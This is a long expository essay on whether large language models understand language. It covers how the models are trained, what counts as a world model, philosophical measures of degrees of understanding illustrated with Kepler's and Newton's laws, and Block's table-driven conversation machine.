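# Do Large Language Models Understand? Partial Understanding and Internal Representations

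## What does it mean to ask whether a language model understands?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given the opening of a sentence, a question or a page of code, it produces a likely continuation piece by piece, which is enough for it to hold a conversation, summarise a contract or write software. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Researchers disagree about whether these systems understand the language they produce and the things it describes, or only reproduce patterns in human writing. A middle view is that the models really do understand some things, but only partly. Assessing this view requires some idea of what happens inside a language model and what counts as understanding.

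### Predicting the next token

Before training, engineers cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces each piece with a number. The model turns each number into a vector, a long list of numbers that starts as a rough representation of what the token might mean, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a token's vector with information from the tokens before it. The vector for "bat" may start out with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the text. After the last layer, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

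Training improves those probabilities. The model receives a stretch of real text, and the training program compares its predictions with the tokens that actually followed. If the model gave the actual next token a probability p, the usual penalty is −log p, which is zero when p is 1, about 0.7 when p is one half, and about 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. The program then adjusts the model's weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. The weights are the numbers, billions of them in a modern model, that determine how each layer transforms the vectors. Roughly speaking, they hold whatever the model has learned, and they stop changing when training stops. The activations are the numbers the model computes when it applies those weights to a particular text to make a prediction, so they differ from text to text.

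Companies then train the model further to follow instructions, give answers that human raters prefer, and write out intermediate reasoning before answering.

The training procedure does not settle how a model works internally, because the penalty depends only on the probabilities the model outputs, not on how it computes them. A model can lower its penalty on the line "47 + 38 =" by storing that line with its answer, or by acquiring a procedure for addition that carries the one. Both methods earn the same score on this line, but they use different internal computations and differ on sums that never occurred in the training text. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, discuss a well-known argument by Murray Shanahan that draws a conclusion about the model from its task. When a user types "The capital city of the Netherlands is", the model's task is to predict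 which word is statistically likely to come next, so, the argument goes, we should not credit it with any knowledge of geography. This describes the task correctly, but the conclusion does not follow from the task alone.

Keller and Eisenmann compare language model training with evolution, which selects only for survival and reproduction but has produced animals that defend territories and form social bonds. Van Dijk and colleagues note that language models come to represent the phrase structure of sentences, although nobody trains them to do so, because it helps with prediction. These replies remove an argument against understanding but don't provide one for it, since a simple goal can be met by either crude or sophisticated methods. Which method a given model uses is an empirical question about its internal workings.

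### Internal representations and world models

An internal representation is a state inside a system that stands for something and that the system uses as standing for it. A state that correlates with something in the world but that the rest of the system ignores is not yet a representation in the full sense. In 2017, for example, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, and found a single unit whose activation tracked whether the reviewer was pleased or displeased. A later paper raised doubts about whether the network relied on that unit to make its predictions, but reached no clear result.

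A world model is an internal representation that preserves the structure of some part of the world and guides the system's behaviour. This is close to the definition in *From task structures to world models* (Yildirim and Paul, 2023). A map of who has been in contact with whom in a town has much more structure than a list of the people who have caught a disease, because relations between entries on the map match relations between people.

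Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, make the idea precise with the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. Call the real living room W. A camera turns the state of the room into an input, by a function α. The first part of the network, f₁, turns that input into activations, and the rest of the network turns the activations into commands to the motors. Now let M be a floor plan with the robot's position marked on it. The activations contain M as a world model if there are two simple functions, φ from the room to the floor plan and g from the activations to the floor plan, such that

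φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))) for every state w of the room.

The floor plan should be the same whether one draws it from the room itself or reads it off the network's activations, though real networks satisfy this only approximately. Both φ and g must be simple, because a complicated enough g could extract a floor plan from almost anything that carries the information. Li and colleagues add that an equally simple function must not be able to read the floor plan off the camera image. If one could, the model was already in the data, and the network has not learned it. The network uses the floor plan only if its commands to the motors depend on it.

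Li and colleagues deliberately make this definition independent of how well the robot cleans. They observe that a program could predict the next position in tic-tac-toe perfectly by looking up move sequences in a stored table, but that it would be unhelpful to describe such a program as having a model of the game.

Engineers also use "world model" in another sense. The survey *World Models* (2026) uses the term for a system that predicts how an environment will change over time and in response to an agent's actions, so that the agent can plan. A whole network can be a world model in this sense without containing one in the sense used by Li and colleagues. Their sense doesn't require the ability to simulate actions. Melanie Mitchell notes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* that the term has become a buzzword with no single agreed definition. In either sense, a world model may leave out details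 of what it represents.

### The dispute as it stood in 2023

Mitchell and Krakauer (2023) give the best-known account of the disagreement in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*. Writing about GPT-3, early ChatGPT, and Google's LaMDA and PaLM, they found two camps.

One camp held that large language models truly understand language and can reason in a general way, though not yet at a human level. Its members relied largely on the quality of the models' text and their scores on standard tests with names like "reading comprehension" and "commonsense reasoning", where the larger models often equalled or surpassed people. The other camp held that training on text teaches a model the form of language but not its meaning. Its members argued that a person knows what a tickle is because she has a body and has felt one, whereas a model has only connected the word with other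 words. In their view, anyone who sees understanding in fluent output has fallen for the Eliza effect, named after a simple 1960s chatbot whose users believed it understood them.

Mitchell and Krakauer give an example of why test scores did not settle the argument. BERT, an early language model, did nearly as well as people on a test of argument comprehension. A typical item argued that felons should be allowed to vote, since a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. It then asked which of two statements fitted the argument, that grand theft auto is a felony or that it is not. Researchers later found that words such as "not" helped to predict the right answer. When they rebalanced the items so that these cues no longer helped, BERT's performance fell to roughly that of random guessing, which showed that its high score had not measured argument comprehension.

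Mitchell and Krakauer cite a poll of natural language processing (NLP) researchers to show how evenly opinion was divided. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked whether respondents agreed that some generative model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense. The poll found that 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. Mitchell and Krakauer give the number of respondents as 480, but the percentages cover only the 327 who had co-authored at least two recent papers at the field's main venues, and leave out those who declined to take a side.

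The statement is about what some possible model could do, so a respondent could agree with it and still think that no model in 2022 understood anything. Michael and colleagues also deliberately left "understand" undefined and told people to answer according to how they thought the field should use the word. Part of the disagreement may therefore be about the word, as answers to two related questions suggest. Agreement rose to 67% when the imagined model also had access to images or other data beyond text, and only 36% thought that text-only tests could in principle measure how well a model understands. Some respondents seem to have believed that a model could gain an understanding from text that no text-only test would reveal.

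A later poll gives only limited support for a shift of opinion. In *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 researchers in several fields between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 36% marked language understanding as something current systems lack, which Højer and colleagues read as a change since 2022. But respondents were ticking items on a list of possible deficiencies, and leaving an item unticked is weak evidence that they think current systems have it. On the same list, 47% left embodiment unticked, although systems like ChatGPT have no bodies. When asked directly whether current systems are intelligent, 29% said yes.

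Mitchell and Krakauer do not side with either camp. They describe human understanding as resting on concepts, which they define as internal mental models that include knowledge of causes. People build these models from little data and compress them heavily, as astronomers did in moving from Ptolemy's epicycles to Kepler's ellipses and then to Newton's law of gravity. Language models seem to work from statistical correlations on a scale no person could handle. There may therefore be distinct modes of understanding, each suited to different problems. Large statistical models would do best where there is a vast written record and performance matters most, while human understanding would do best where data are scarce and causal mechanisms are strong.

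This is attractive, but it doesn't explain why the models' way of handling language, if it differs so much from ours, counts as a mode of understanding rather than a very good substitute for it. Explaining that requires an account of what understanding consists in. Better performance will not be enough. The models have improved enormously since 2023, and as Keller and Eisenmann note, they reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, yet the argument about understanding has continued.

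### Systems, targets and accounts of understanding

In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) offer a framework for stating such accounts without defending any one of them. They first put the question as "Does S understand T?", where S is a system and T is a target.

S and T can each refer to different things. S might be language models as a class, one trained model such as GPT-4, that model with internet access, or the model and the person prompting it, taken as a unit. A failure of GPT-4 on its own shows little about what GPT-4 with a search engine can do, and less about language models in general. T might be English syntax, the meanings of words, logic problems or a particular human being. A system can understand one of these and not another, and what counts as understanding may also vary, since understanding a programming language is rather different from understanding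 a friend.

Chen and colleagues sort proposals about the relation between S and T into two families. On a model-based account, understanding consists in what a system has inside it, such as a world model of the target. On an ability-based account, it consists in what the system can do, such as make predictions, solve problems, and answer questions about what would have happened had things been different. A difficulty for model-based accounts is that most people would hesitate to say that someone understands Newton's law of gravitation if her brain encodes it but she misapplies it whenever it comes up. This suggests that the right internal structure is not enough if the system cannot use it correctly. Defenders of ability-based accounts have to explain how a finite number of observed successes can establish a general ability. Performance can also overstate ability, as BERT's did, or understate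 it. Hybrid accounts require both an internal model and an ability.

Either kind of account can also require a suitable causal history or subjective experience. Suppose an AI therapist has learned about a patient called Alex over many sessions, and that sessions with a second, very similar Alex would have left it in exactly the same state. Someone who thinks the system understands only the Alex it has met must think history matters to understanding, because the system's internal states and abilities would be the same in either case. Requiring subjective experience is most plausible for targets such as love or grief, where someone who has never felt them seems to miss part of what there is to understand. Even there, Chen and colleagues suggest, experience may matter only as a way to build the right internal model, and the model itself would then be the understanding.

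### LOOK-UP and EQUATION

Chen and colleagues test these accounts on a pair of imaginary systems. Both receive a number of seconds and return the distance that an object falls in that time. LOOK-UP contains a lookup table, that is, a stored list of inputs with their outputs, taken from a finite set of observations. EQUATION computes the distance from the formula

d = ½ × g × t²

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared, and t is the time. For one second it returns 4.9 metres, for two seconds 19.6. On a certain test LOOK-UP gives the right answer for 83% of the inputs and EQUATION for 76%. EQUATION does worse because its formula ignores air resistance, and real objects fall through air, whereas the entries in the table record how far things actually fell.

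Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode, the two scientists in the example, disagree about which system understands falling objects more deeply. Dr Benchmark chooses LOOK-UP because it scored higher. Dr Decode chooses EQUATION because it contains the relation between time and distance, which LOOK-UP's table leaves implicit at best. They agree on every fact in the case but disagree about how the score relates to understanding. Dr Benchmark thinks performance on the test is at least part of what understanding is, so a system that scores higher understands more. Dr Decode thinks the score is only indirect evidence of something inside the system, which in this case can be checked directly.

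Dr Benchmark's position is weaker than it needs to be, because the ranking depends on which questions the test includes. Suppose LOOK-UP is always right about times in its table and has no answer for any other. Then its 83% means that 83 out of every 100 questions concerned times in the table. On a new test where only 50 did, LOOK-UP would score 50%, while EQUATION's score could stay about the same, as long as air resistance mattered no more than before. For example, if the table has entries only for whole seconds and the question is about 2.5 seconds, EQUATION returns 30.6 metres and LOOK-UP returns nothing.

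A more careful ability-based account therefore counts success on new cases as well. It implies, as Dr Decode believes, that EQUATION understands more than LOOK-UP, but for a different reason. On the ability-based account, LOOK-UP's failure at 2.5 seconds is the deficiency itself, while Dr Decode sees it as a symptom of one. The difference would matter if someone kept adding entries until the table covered every input that anyone would ever try, a possibility the philosopher Ned Block raised with an imaginary machine that converses from stored tables. No test would then distinguish the two systems, so a pure ability-based account would give no reason to think LOOK-UP understands less, but a model-based account still would.

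The extra requirements complicate the verdict. LOOK-UP's entries may come from measurements of real objects falling on Earth. That would be an excellent causal history, but it would only support the claim that LOOK-UP understands those falls, not gravity. The example doesn't specify where EQUATION got its formula. Presumably neither system has experience, so that requirement does not distinguish them.

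The same distinction applies to tests in everyday use. Chen and colleagues mention that GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam. For human candidates, that is good evidence of legal understanding, because people who can pass usually also know the law and can apply it to cases the exam left out. The same inference works for a language model only if similar facts are true of the model, and the score alone cannot establish that.

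### What "genuine" means

Critics often say that language models lack "real" or "genuine" understanding, but van Dijk and colleagues complain, with some justice, that they seldom explain the adjective. The most useful contrast is between a literal claim and a convenient way of speaking. People say that a thermostat thinks the room is cold without meaning that it literally has thoughts. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for the general strategy of attributing beliefs and desires to a thing in order to predict its behaviour. For example, if we suppose that a man running towards a bus stop wants to catch the bus, we can expect him to wave at the driver.

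Van Dijk and colleagues propose treating talk of understanding in language models in the same spirit. They argue that we never observe mental states in other people either, only behaviour, so denying a machine "real" understanding makes a claim about something that is in principle inaccessible from outside. They think it is better to ask when attributing understanding is useful.

That argument is strong for subjective experience but much weaker for understanding on a model-based account. On that account, understanding depends on internal structure, and researchers can record the activation of every artificial neuron in a language model, which no brain scanner can do for a person. Van Dijk and colleagues do not object to such research, which they place at a different level of explanation. But if it can bear on whether a model has the right structure, then researchers can test the literal claim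 that the model understands, and that claim may turn out false even where it remains convenient to talk as if it were true. "Genuine" understanding, in this sense, is understanding that a system literally has on some stated account. It need not be humanlike, complete or conscious unless the account requires it.

There are four main positions on whether language models understand. The first is that they don't understand at all. In a public debate reported in the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender argued that a chatbot's output makes sense only because its readers make sense of it. The second is that models have partial understanding, which falls short in breadth, depth, accuracy or coherence. Bender's opponent, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, leaned toward this view when he called understanding a continuum. The third is that models understand fully,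 in the same sense as a competent person. The enthusiasts in Mitchell and Krakauer's survey came close to this view, though even they said "not yet" about human-level understanding. The fourth is that models have something of a different kind, such as the "instrumental knowledge" that Yildirim and Paul define by a set of abilities and contrast with people's ordinary "worldly" knowledge. Each position is about a particular model and a particular thing to be understood, so one person can hold several at once, for example by thinking that a model fully understands English grammar but doesn't understand at all what a strawberry tastes like.

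## Does understanding come in degrees, and can it rest on inaccurate ideas?

Saying that a language model partly understands something assumes that understanding can be partial. Most philosophers who study understanding think it can be, because of the kind of thing that people understand. Knowledge of a single fact does not seem to work that way. A person either knows that the next train arrives at 4:15 or doesn't. They can be more or less sure of the time, but they can't know 60% of it.

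### Grasping how things connect

A person can know that it is raining by looking outside, without knowing why it is raining or when it will stop. To understand even a small event, she has to connect it with something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of a person who understands why her coffee spilled once she connects the spill with her knee knocking the table.

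Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, find broad agreement that understanding involves grasping connections. Jonathan Kvanvig describes it as a grasp of the explanatory and conceptual links between pieces of information, and Stephen Grimm and Wayne Riggs describe it as seeing how the parts of something hang together. Kvanvig and Riggs place these connections among a person's beliefs, which support one another and form a coherent whole, while Grimm places them in the world, as relations of dependence such as cause and effect. On Grimm's view, grasping these relations takmore than agreeing that they exist. Someone who grasps how an engine works, for example, can anticipate how a change in one part will affect the others.

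Understanding comes in degrees because a subject such as engines or the American Civil War contains many connections, and a person can grasp a few of them or most of them. Knowledge of a subject also comes in degrees, since people can know more or fewer facts about it, but understanding depends on connecting the facts rather than on how many one knows. *Understanding Phenomena* (Kelp, 2015) illustrates this with a man who knows four things: a drop of liquid turned a piece of blue litmus paper red, acids and only acids do this, the liquid was an acid, and the paper turned red because the liquid was an acid. Normally we would say that he understands what happened fairly well. But if he heard each fact from a different person in a different language and has not yet put them together, he understands little or nothing, even though he knows just as much. Learning more facts in the same way would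 not help him much.

So we need some other measure of how much a person understands. Philosophers have proposed at least five, and the history of astronomy is a good case to test them on.

### Kepler's law and Newton's

Johannes Kepler's third law, published in 1619, relates the time T that a planet takes to go round the Sun to its average distance a from the Sun:

T² ∝ a³

If we measure a planet's orbital period T in years and its average distance from the Sun a in multiples of the Earth's distance, then T² = a³. Mars is 1.52 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and takes 1.88 years to complete an orbit. A planet four times as far from the Sun as the Earth would take eight years.

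Isaac Newton later derived this relation from his laws of motion and gravity. The derivation is short for a circular orbit. The Sun, with mass M, pulls a planet of mass m with a force of GMm/a², where G is a constant of nature. Holding the planet in a circle at speed v takes a force of mv²/a. The planet covers the circumference 2πa in time T, so v = 2πa/T. If we set the two forces equal and substitute for v, the planet's mass cancels and we get

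T² = 4π²a³/(GM)

Suppose the Sun had twice its mass. Kepler's law contains no term for the Sun's mass, so it gives us no way to work out what would happen to the year. In Newton's formula, doubling M halves T², so at the same orbital distance the year shrinks by a factor of √2, from about 365 days to 258. (If the Sun's mass doubled overnight, the Earth would not stay at the same distance. It would drop into a smaller, elongated orbit with a year of about 141 days, which one can also calculate from Newton's laws.)

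Almost everyone would agree that someone who knows only Kepler's law understands the planets' motions to some extent, and that someone who knows Newton's theory understands them better. A good measure of understanding should explain why both are true.

### Five ways to measure understanding

James Woodward measures an explanation by the range of "what if things had been different" questions it enables us to answer. *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II* (Hitchcock and Woodward 2003) develops this measure into an account of depth, on which one explanation is deeper than another if the generalisation it uses would stay true under a wider range of changes to the thing we are explaining. Its example, much like the one above, is Galileo's law, which relates the height from which an object falls to the time it takes. The law would give the wrong time on Mars, but Newton's laws hold there too because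 they include the planet's mass and radius as variables. Similarly, Kepler's law covers changes in a planet's distance, while Newton's formula also covers changes in the mass of the Sun.

The changes must be to the system in question. Hitchcock and Woodward point out that joining Galileo's law to a law about gases would give a single statement with a wider scope than either. That statement would not deepen our explanation of why a stone took three seconds to fall.

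Alison Hills measures understanding by what a person can do with explanations. Someone who understands why something is so can follow an explanation of it, give one herself, and apply it to similar cases. Hills thinks accepting a true explanation is not enough. In her example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia reports it, someone might take another person's word that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy, but have only a dim sense of how owing that help makes giving right.

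On this measure, someone who has only Kepler's law has some of the abilities. She can work out how long a newly discovered planet's year is from its distance. She can also work out that the planet four times as far away moves at half the Earth's speed, since it has four times as far to go and takes eight times as long. But she can't explain why it moves more slowly. Someone who has Newton's theory can explain that the Sun's pull is sixteen times weaker there, and that at the Earth's speed the planet would fly off instead of staying in its circle.

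Kelp doubts that understanding consists in abilities. He imagines a being who knows everything, including what follows from what, but who is completely passive and can't draw inferences or make predictions. It seems wrong to say that this being doesn't understand things. Kelp therefore defines the ideal understanding of something as complete and maximally well-connected knowledge of it. In maximally well-connected knowledge, a person's beliefs rest on one another in the way that the facts support and explain one another. The closer someone is to this ideal, the more she understands.

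Newton's follower is closer than Kepler's in both completeness and connection. She knows that the length of the year also depends on the Sun's mass, and she believes Kepler's law because it follows from how gravity works, not only because it fits the planets' figures. It is harder to compare an astronomer who knows Kepler's law and the orbits of two hundred moons with a student who knows Newton's theory but has never heard of any moon except ours. Kelp doesn't offer a rule for weighing completeness against connection, and notes that nobody else has a detailed account of degrees either.

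He offers a rule for when we can say that someone understands without mentioning a degree. "She understands it" is true if she is close enough to the ideal to carry out whatever task matters in the context, assuming she has any other skills the task requires. A teacher can truly say that a ten-year-old understands the geography of Scotland, even though a committee hiring a geography professor would be right to deny it of the same child. Someone who knows only Kepler's law may therefore count as understanding orbits at an amateur astronomy club, but not in a team planning a space mission.

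Philip Kitcher's measure is how much a principle unifies. He holds that science improves our understanding by deriving descriptions of many phenomena from the same few patterns of argument, which leaves fewer facts that we simply have to accept. Newton's theory does far better than Kepler's law on this measure, because we can derive the orbits of planets and comets, the fall of an apple and the tides from the same laws. With Kepler's law alone, we have to accept that T² is proportional to a³, and that the constant of proportionality has one value for the Sun's planets and another for Jupiter's moons.

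The last measure is compression. Wilkenfeld argues in *Understanding as Compression* that one person understands something better than another if she can generate more useful information about it from a smaller accurate representation. He describes a fellow student who prepared for a logic exam by memorising a long proof from beginning to end. If the student had forgotten even a trivial step, he would have been lost. An experienced logician probably couldn't recite the proof, but she could reconstruct it from its main idea and the rules of the system. To make "smaller" precise, Wilkenfeld borrows a measure from statistics called minimum description length, which adds the length of a rule to the length of whatever one must still record in addition to it.

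Kepler's law compresses the planets' periods very well, since we can calculate all of them from one constant and a list of distances. Newton's formula gives the same periods but takes longer to write down. If we add Jupiter's moons, Kepler's law needs a second constant and Newton's formula needs a second mass, so Newton's still has no advantage. Newton's theory compresses better only when we also want to know other things that depend on the same masses, such as how far Jupiter will deflect a passing comet. So which one ranks higher by compression depends on how much we are trying to understand.

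Wilkenfeld accepts a similar result in another case. Suppose 22 data points lie roughly along a simple curve, and a much more complicated curve passes closer to them. He concedes that the complicated curve gives more understanding of those 22 points taken by themselves. The simple curve gives a better understanding of their place in the world, because it will predict new points more accurately.

The five measures rank Kepler and Newton the same way, at least when the target is broad enough, but their rankings don't always match. Hitchcock and Woodward imagine two circuits of nerve cells, one found in animals as different as snails and humans, and the other in a single species of snail. The generalisations about the first circuit unify more, so Kitcher's measure seems to rank them as deeper. But both sets of generalisations may hold under exactly the same changes to the nerve cells, in which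 case Woodward's measure ranks them equally. Woodward's verdict seems right here, since the fact that other animals lack the snail's circuit doesn't make our understanding of it any worse.

 

A deeper explanation can also be less accurate. Hitchcock and Woodward note that a formula fitted to measurements of plants may predict their height better than a deeper theory of how plants grow, much as LOOK-UP outscored EQUATION. They conclude that depth has several dimensions, so one explanation can be deeper than another in one respect and shallower in another.

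### Can falsehoods provide understanding?

Strictly speaking, neither Kepler's law nor Newton's formula is true. The planet also pulls on the Sun, so the M in the formula should be M + m. Leaving out m makes the calculated year too long by about 47 seconds for the Earth, and by about two days for Jupiter, which takes nearly twelve years to orbit the Sun. The formula also ignores the pull of the other planets, and Einstein's theory corrects Newton's account of gravity.

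This matters because knowledge is factive, meaning it requires truth. Nobody can know that the Sun goes round the Earth, however good their reasons for believing it. If understanding is factive too, it is unclear how people can understand planetary motion through a false formula.

Catherine Elgin argues that understanding is not factive, meaning that it can rest on claims that aren't true. Scientists constantly use idealisations, assumptions they know to be false, such as frictionless planes and perfectly rational agents. The ideal gas law treats the molecules of a gas as if they exerted no forces on one another at a distance. In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, Elgin (2022) argues that scientists should leave such things out, because too much information hides the pattern. Planetary orbits support her point. If we insist on exact figures, T²/a³ is slightly different for every planet, and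 the simple relation that Kepler found disappears.

Elgin compares an idealisation to a paint sample in a hardware store. The sample may differ subtly from the shade it stands for, but it still shows a customer what the shade is like. She thinks the regularities that a good model reveals are real, so she is not claiming that every falsehood can support understanding.

Factivists accept that idealisations are useful but deny that the false part belongs to the understanding. Michael Strevens thinks that an idealisation picks out which factors make a difference. For example, setting the forces between molecules to zero indicates that they don't matter to the behaviour we want to explain, which is true. Lawler (2019), in *Scientific understanding and felicitous legitimate falsehoods*, argues that falsehoods enable us to understand, but that only the truths we extract from them are part of what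 we understand. Rice, in *Understanding Realism*, also defends factive understanding while granting that our best models are inaccurate throughout. He thinks scientists can use an inaccurate model to learn truths about what is possible and what would happen in other circumstances.

The factivists' reply works well for Newton's formula. A competent physicist learns from it the truth that a planet's year depends almost entirely on its distance from the Sun and the Sun's mass, and hardly at all on the planet's own mass. It is less clear what to say when nobody can state the relevant truths without using the model. Lawler accepts that a falsehood can be valuable because of the specific falsehood it is, which concedes a good deal to Elgin. The remaining dispute is whether the falsehood is part of the understanding or a means of getting it.

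The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that Strevens and Angela Potochnik, who sides with Elgin, may also disagree partly about what they are trying to explain. Jupiter's own mass makes no difference if we want to explain why the planet takes about twelve years to go round the Sun. But its mass does make a difference if we want to explain the exact time, and the formula then misrepresents the case.

On an intermediate view, understanding requires the central claims to be true but allows minor errors elsewhere. Newton's formula provides understanding on this view because leaving out the planet's mass is a minor error. Ptolemy's system provides much less, or none, because its central claim, that the heavens turn around a stationary Earth, is false. The view is most plausible for understanding a whole subject rather than a single event. If I blame lightning for burning down my house when the cause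 was faulty wiring, my explanation contains nothing else that could help me understand the fire.

It is hard to say which claims are central. Physicists rely on the false assumption that gas molecules exert no forces on one another when they derive the ideal gas law, so the assumption is hardly peripheral. Lawler rejects the intermediate view for idealisations altogether, arguing that they belong neither to the core of our understanding nor to its periphery.

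### Incomplete and inaccurate representations

A representation can fall short by leaving things out or by getting things wrong. Leaving things out is not a serious problem for anyone in this debate. Kepler's law omits the Sun's mass and a street map omits building heights, but each captures some real connections. Kelp holds that an incomplete grasp is simply further from the ideal, and Elgin argues that an omission can be an improvement.

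Factivists and non-factivists treat errors differently. A factivist who follows Lawler will set aside the false parts of a representation and ask what true connections are left. If there are many, the person or system understands a good deal despite the errors. On the intermediate view, understanding depends on whether the errors affect the core. A non-factivist can count even the false parts as contributing to understanding if they help to bring out a real pattern. *Explicating objectual understanding* (2019) treats accuracy itself as a matter of degree. On this account, how well someone understands a subject through a theory depends on how well she can use the theory, how well it fits the facts, and how well justified she is in relying on it. An error then lowers the degree of understanding but doesn't necessarily eliminate it.

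Elgin's argument does not apply to every error, however. A physicist who leaves out Jupiter's mass knows she has done so, and knows roughly when it would matter. Someone who believes that planets have no mass is mistaken even if he writes down the same formula, and he will go wrong where she would not, for instance with two stars of similar mass that orbit each other. Chemists once explained fire by the release of phlogiston, a substance that does not exist, and philosophers disagree about whether those chemists understood combustion at all. To defend them on Elgin's grounds, one would have to show that the phlogiston theory brought out real patterns, not just that scientists often find falsehoods useful.

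Accuracy may not be enough either. Kelp imagines a woman who invents a detailed story in which Indian elephants evolved from tiny elephants at the bottom of the ocean. She can elaborate the story and draw inferences from it. He argues that even if the story happened to be true, inventing it would not have helped her understand how elephants evolved, because she doesn't know any of it. Kvanvig is more tolerant of luck. He thinks someone could come to understand a period of history from a book full of errors if her dyslexia happened to turn each error into a truth. But he still requires a person's view to fit the evidence she has, and the woman in Kelp's example has none.

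Kelp's account also assumes that understanding requires beliefs. Chen and colleagues note that whether AI systems have beliefs is controversial, and suggest extending such accounts to other internal representations that carry similar information about causes and explanations.

### Is there a lower limit?

Even if understanding comes in degrees, some people or machines may have none. A critic can accept any of the five measures and still maintain that a particular person or machine scores zero. Anyone who attributes partial understanding therefore needs to say where understanding begins.

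Kelp deliberately leaves open whether understanding has a minimum. He thinks philosophers have gone wrong by starting from one, since they tend to set it so high that they exclude ordinary cases. His contextual rule can't supply a minimum, because its threshold changes with the task. The man who learned about litmus paper in four languages could pass a quiz on what colour it turned, although Kelp describes him as understanding little or nothing. Wilkenfeld's measure only compares people, so it doesn't settle whether the lower-ranked of two people understands at all.

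Hitchcock and Woodward propose a threshold that a generalisation must meet to explain anything, with a continuum above it. Men who take birth control pills don't become pregnant, but the pills don't explain this, because the men wouldn't become pregnant without them either. This generalisation falls below the threshold. A rough formula for a plant's height in terms of water and fertiliser is slightly above it, because it correctly predicts what somewhat more water would do. Hitchcock and Woodward add that the predictions must hold for a range of values around the actual one, not just at a few scattered points.

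They argue that Kitcher can't draw the line this way and also place explanations on a continuum. He excludes the explanation by birth control pills because another explanation, that the person is male, belongs to a more unified set. But if being less unified is enough to disqualify an explanation, Kepler's law stopped explaining anything once Newton's theory was available. If it isn't enough, the pills count as a shallow explanation.

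Philosophers still dispute where the threshold lies. Bradford Skow thinks that someone who knows litmus paper turned red because it was in acid doesn't understand why it turned red unless she also knows how acid has this effect. Grimm replies that this standard would rule out most everyday understanding. I understand why my eyes water when I chop onions, even if I know nothing about the chemistry. Wilkenfeld similarly says that his six-year-old daughter understands that he is late because a meeting ran long, but that his wife, who has sat through such meetings, understands it better.

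The lower threshold is more plausible. If understanding always required knowing how a cause produces its effect, Newton would not have understood the orbits of the planets, since he could not explain how gravity acts across empty space. But even a low threshold excludes some people who can give correct answers. Someone who has only memorised how long each of the eight planets takes to orbit the Sun cannot work out how long a ninth would take.

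## How does a language model differ from a table of word statistics?

Many people who deny that language models understand anything think a model is like someone who has memorised the orbits of the eight planets. On their view, it has stored a vast number of facts about which words follow which, and it answers well because it has stored so many, not because anything in it connects them. Beckmann and Queloz call this the deflationary view and reject it, but they grant that it is the simplest explanation of what the models do.

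### Counting words

The simplest program that fits this description is an n-gram model. An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens, and the program counts how often each sequence occurs in a body of text. To predict the next token, it looks up the n − 1 tokens before it (the context) and divides one count by another:

P(token | context) = count(context, then token) / count(context)

Suppose "The best pet is a" occurs 1,000 times in the text, and the next word is "dog" 600 times and "cat" 300 times. The program gives "dog" a probability of 0.6 and "cat" 0.3. It contains nothing else about dogs or cats. As n grows, its output becomes more fluent, because longer stretches of it copy something a person wrote.

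On the deflationary view, a large language model does much the same thing as a table of word statistics, on a far larger scale and perhaps with some shallow heuristics added. Bender, Gebru and colleagues gave this view its slogan in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) ("stochastic" means random). Bender explained the metaphor to Tech Brew (2021), saying that a model is "haphazardly fitting together" what it has seen in its training data. Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that the metaphor was only one part of a wider critique, which covered the models' size, the origins of their data and the harms of humanlike text.

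Even as language models have improved, Bender still says that they only manipulate the form of language (El País, *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna*, 2026). In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026), Bender and Inie add that even flawless performance of a task we associate with intelligence would not make a system intelligent.

The slogan combines a claim about mechanism, that models recombine sequences they have seen, with a claim about meaning, that nothing in this process refers to anything. Researchers can test the first claim fairly directly by looking inside a model, but it is less clear how their findings bear on the second.

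### Block's conversation machine

Ned Block's imagined machine, which converses from stored tables, is the basis of the best-known argument that flawless performance is not enough for intelligence. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) attacks a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. In it, Block imagines a team of programmers who list every conversation that two people could type in an hour and in which one side makes sense throughout. The list is enormous but finite, because people can type only so much in an hour. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

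When a judge types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations on the list that begin with A, picks one at random and prints that conversation's second sentence, B. When the judge replies with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them.

This machine would respond sensibly to anything for an hour, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun as a reply to exactly that conversation. He compares the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Once we know the man's method, his brilliant games are no evidence that he is a brilliant player. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

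Block does not require an intelligent system to work as we do, and says it would be chauvinism to deny that Martians were intelligent just because their minds worked differently. He also accepts that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own, even though people had built it. His table lacks a certain "richness" of processing, though he admits that he can't say exactly what that richness is. So his argument counts against language models only if they produce their answers in something like the way his machine does.

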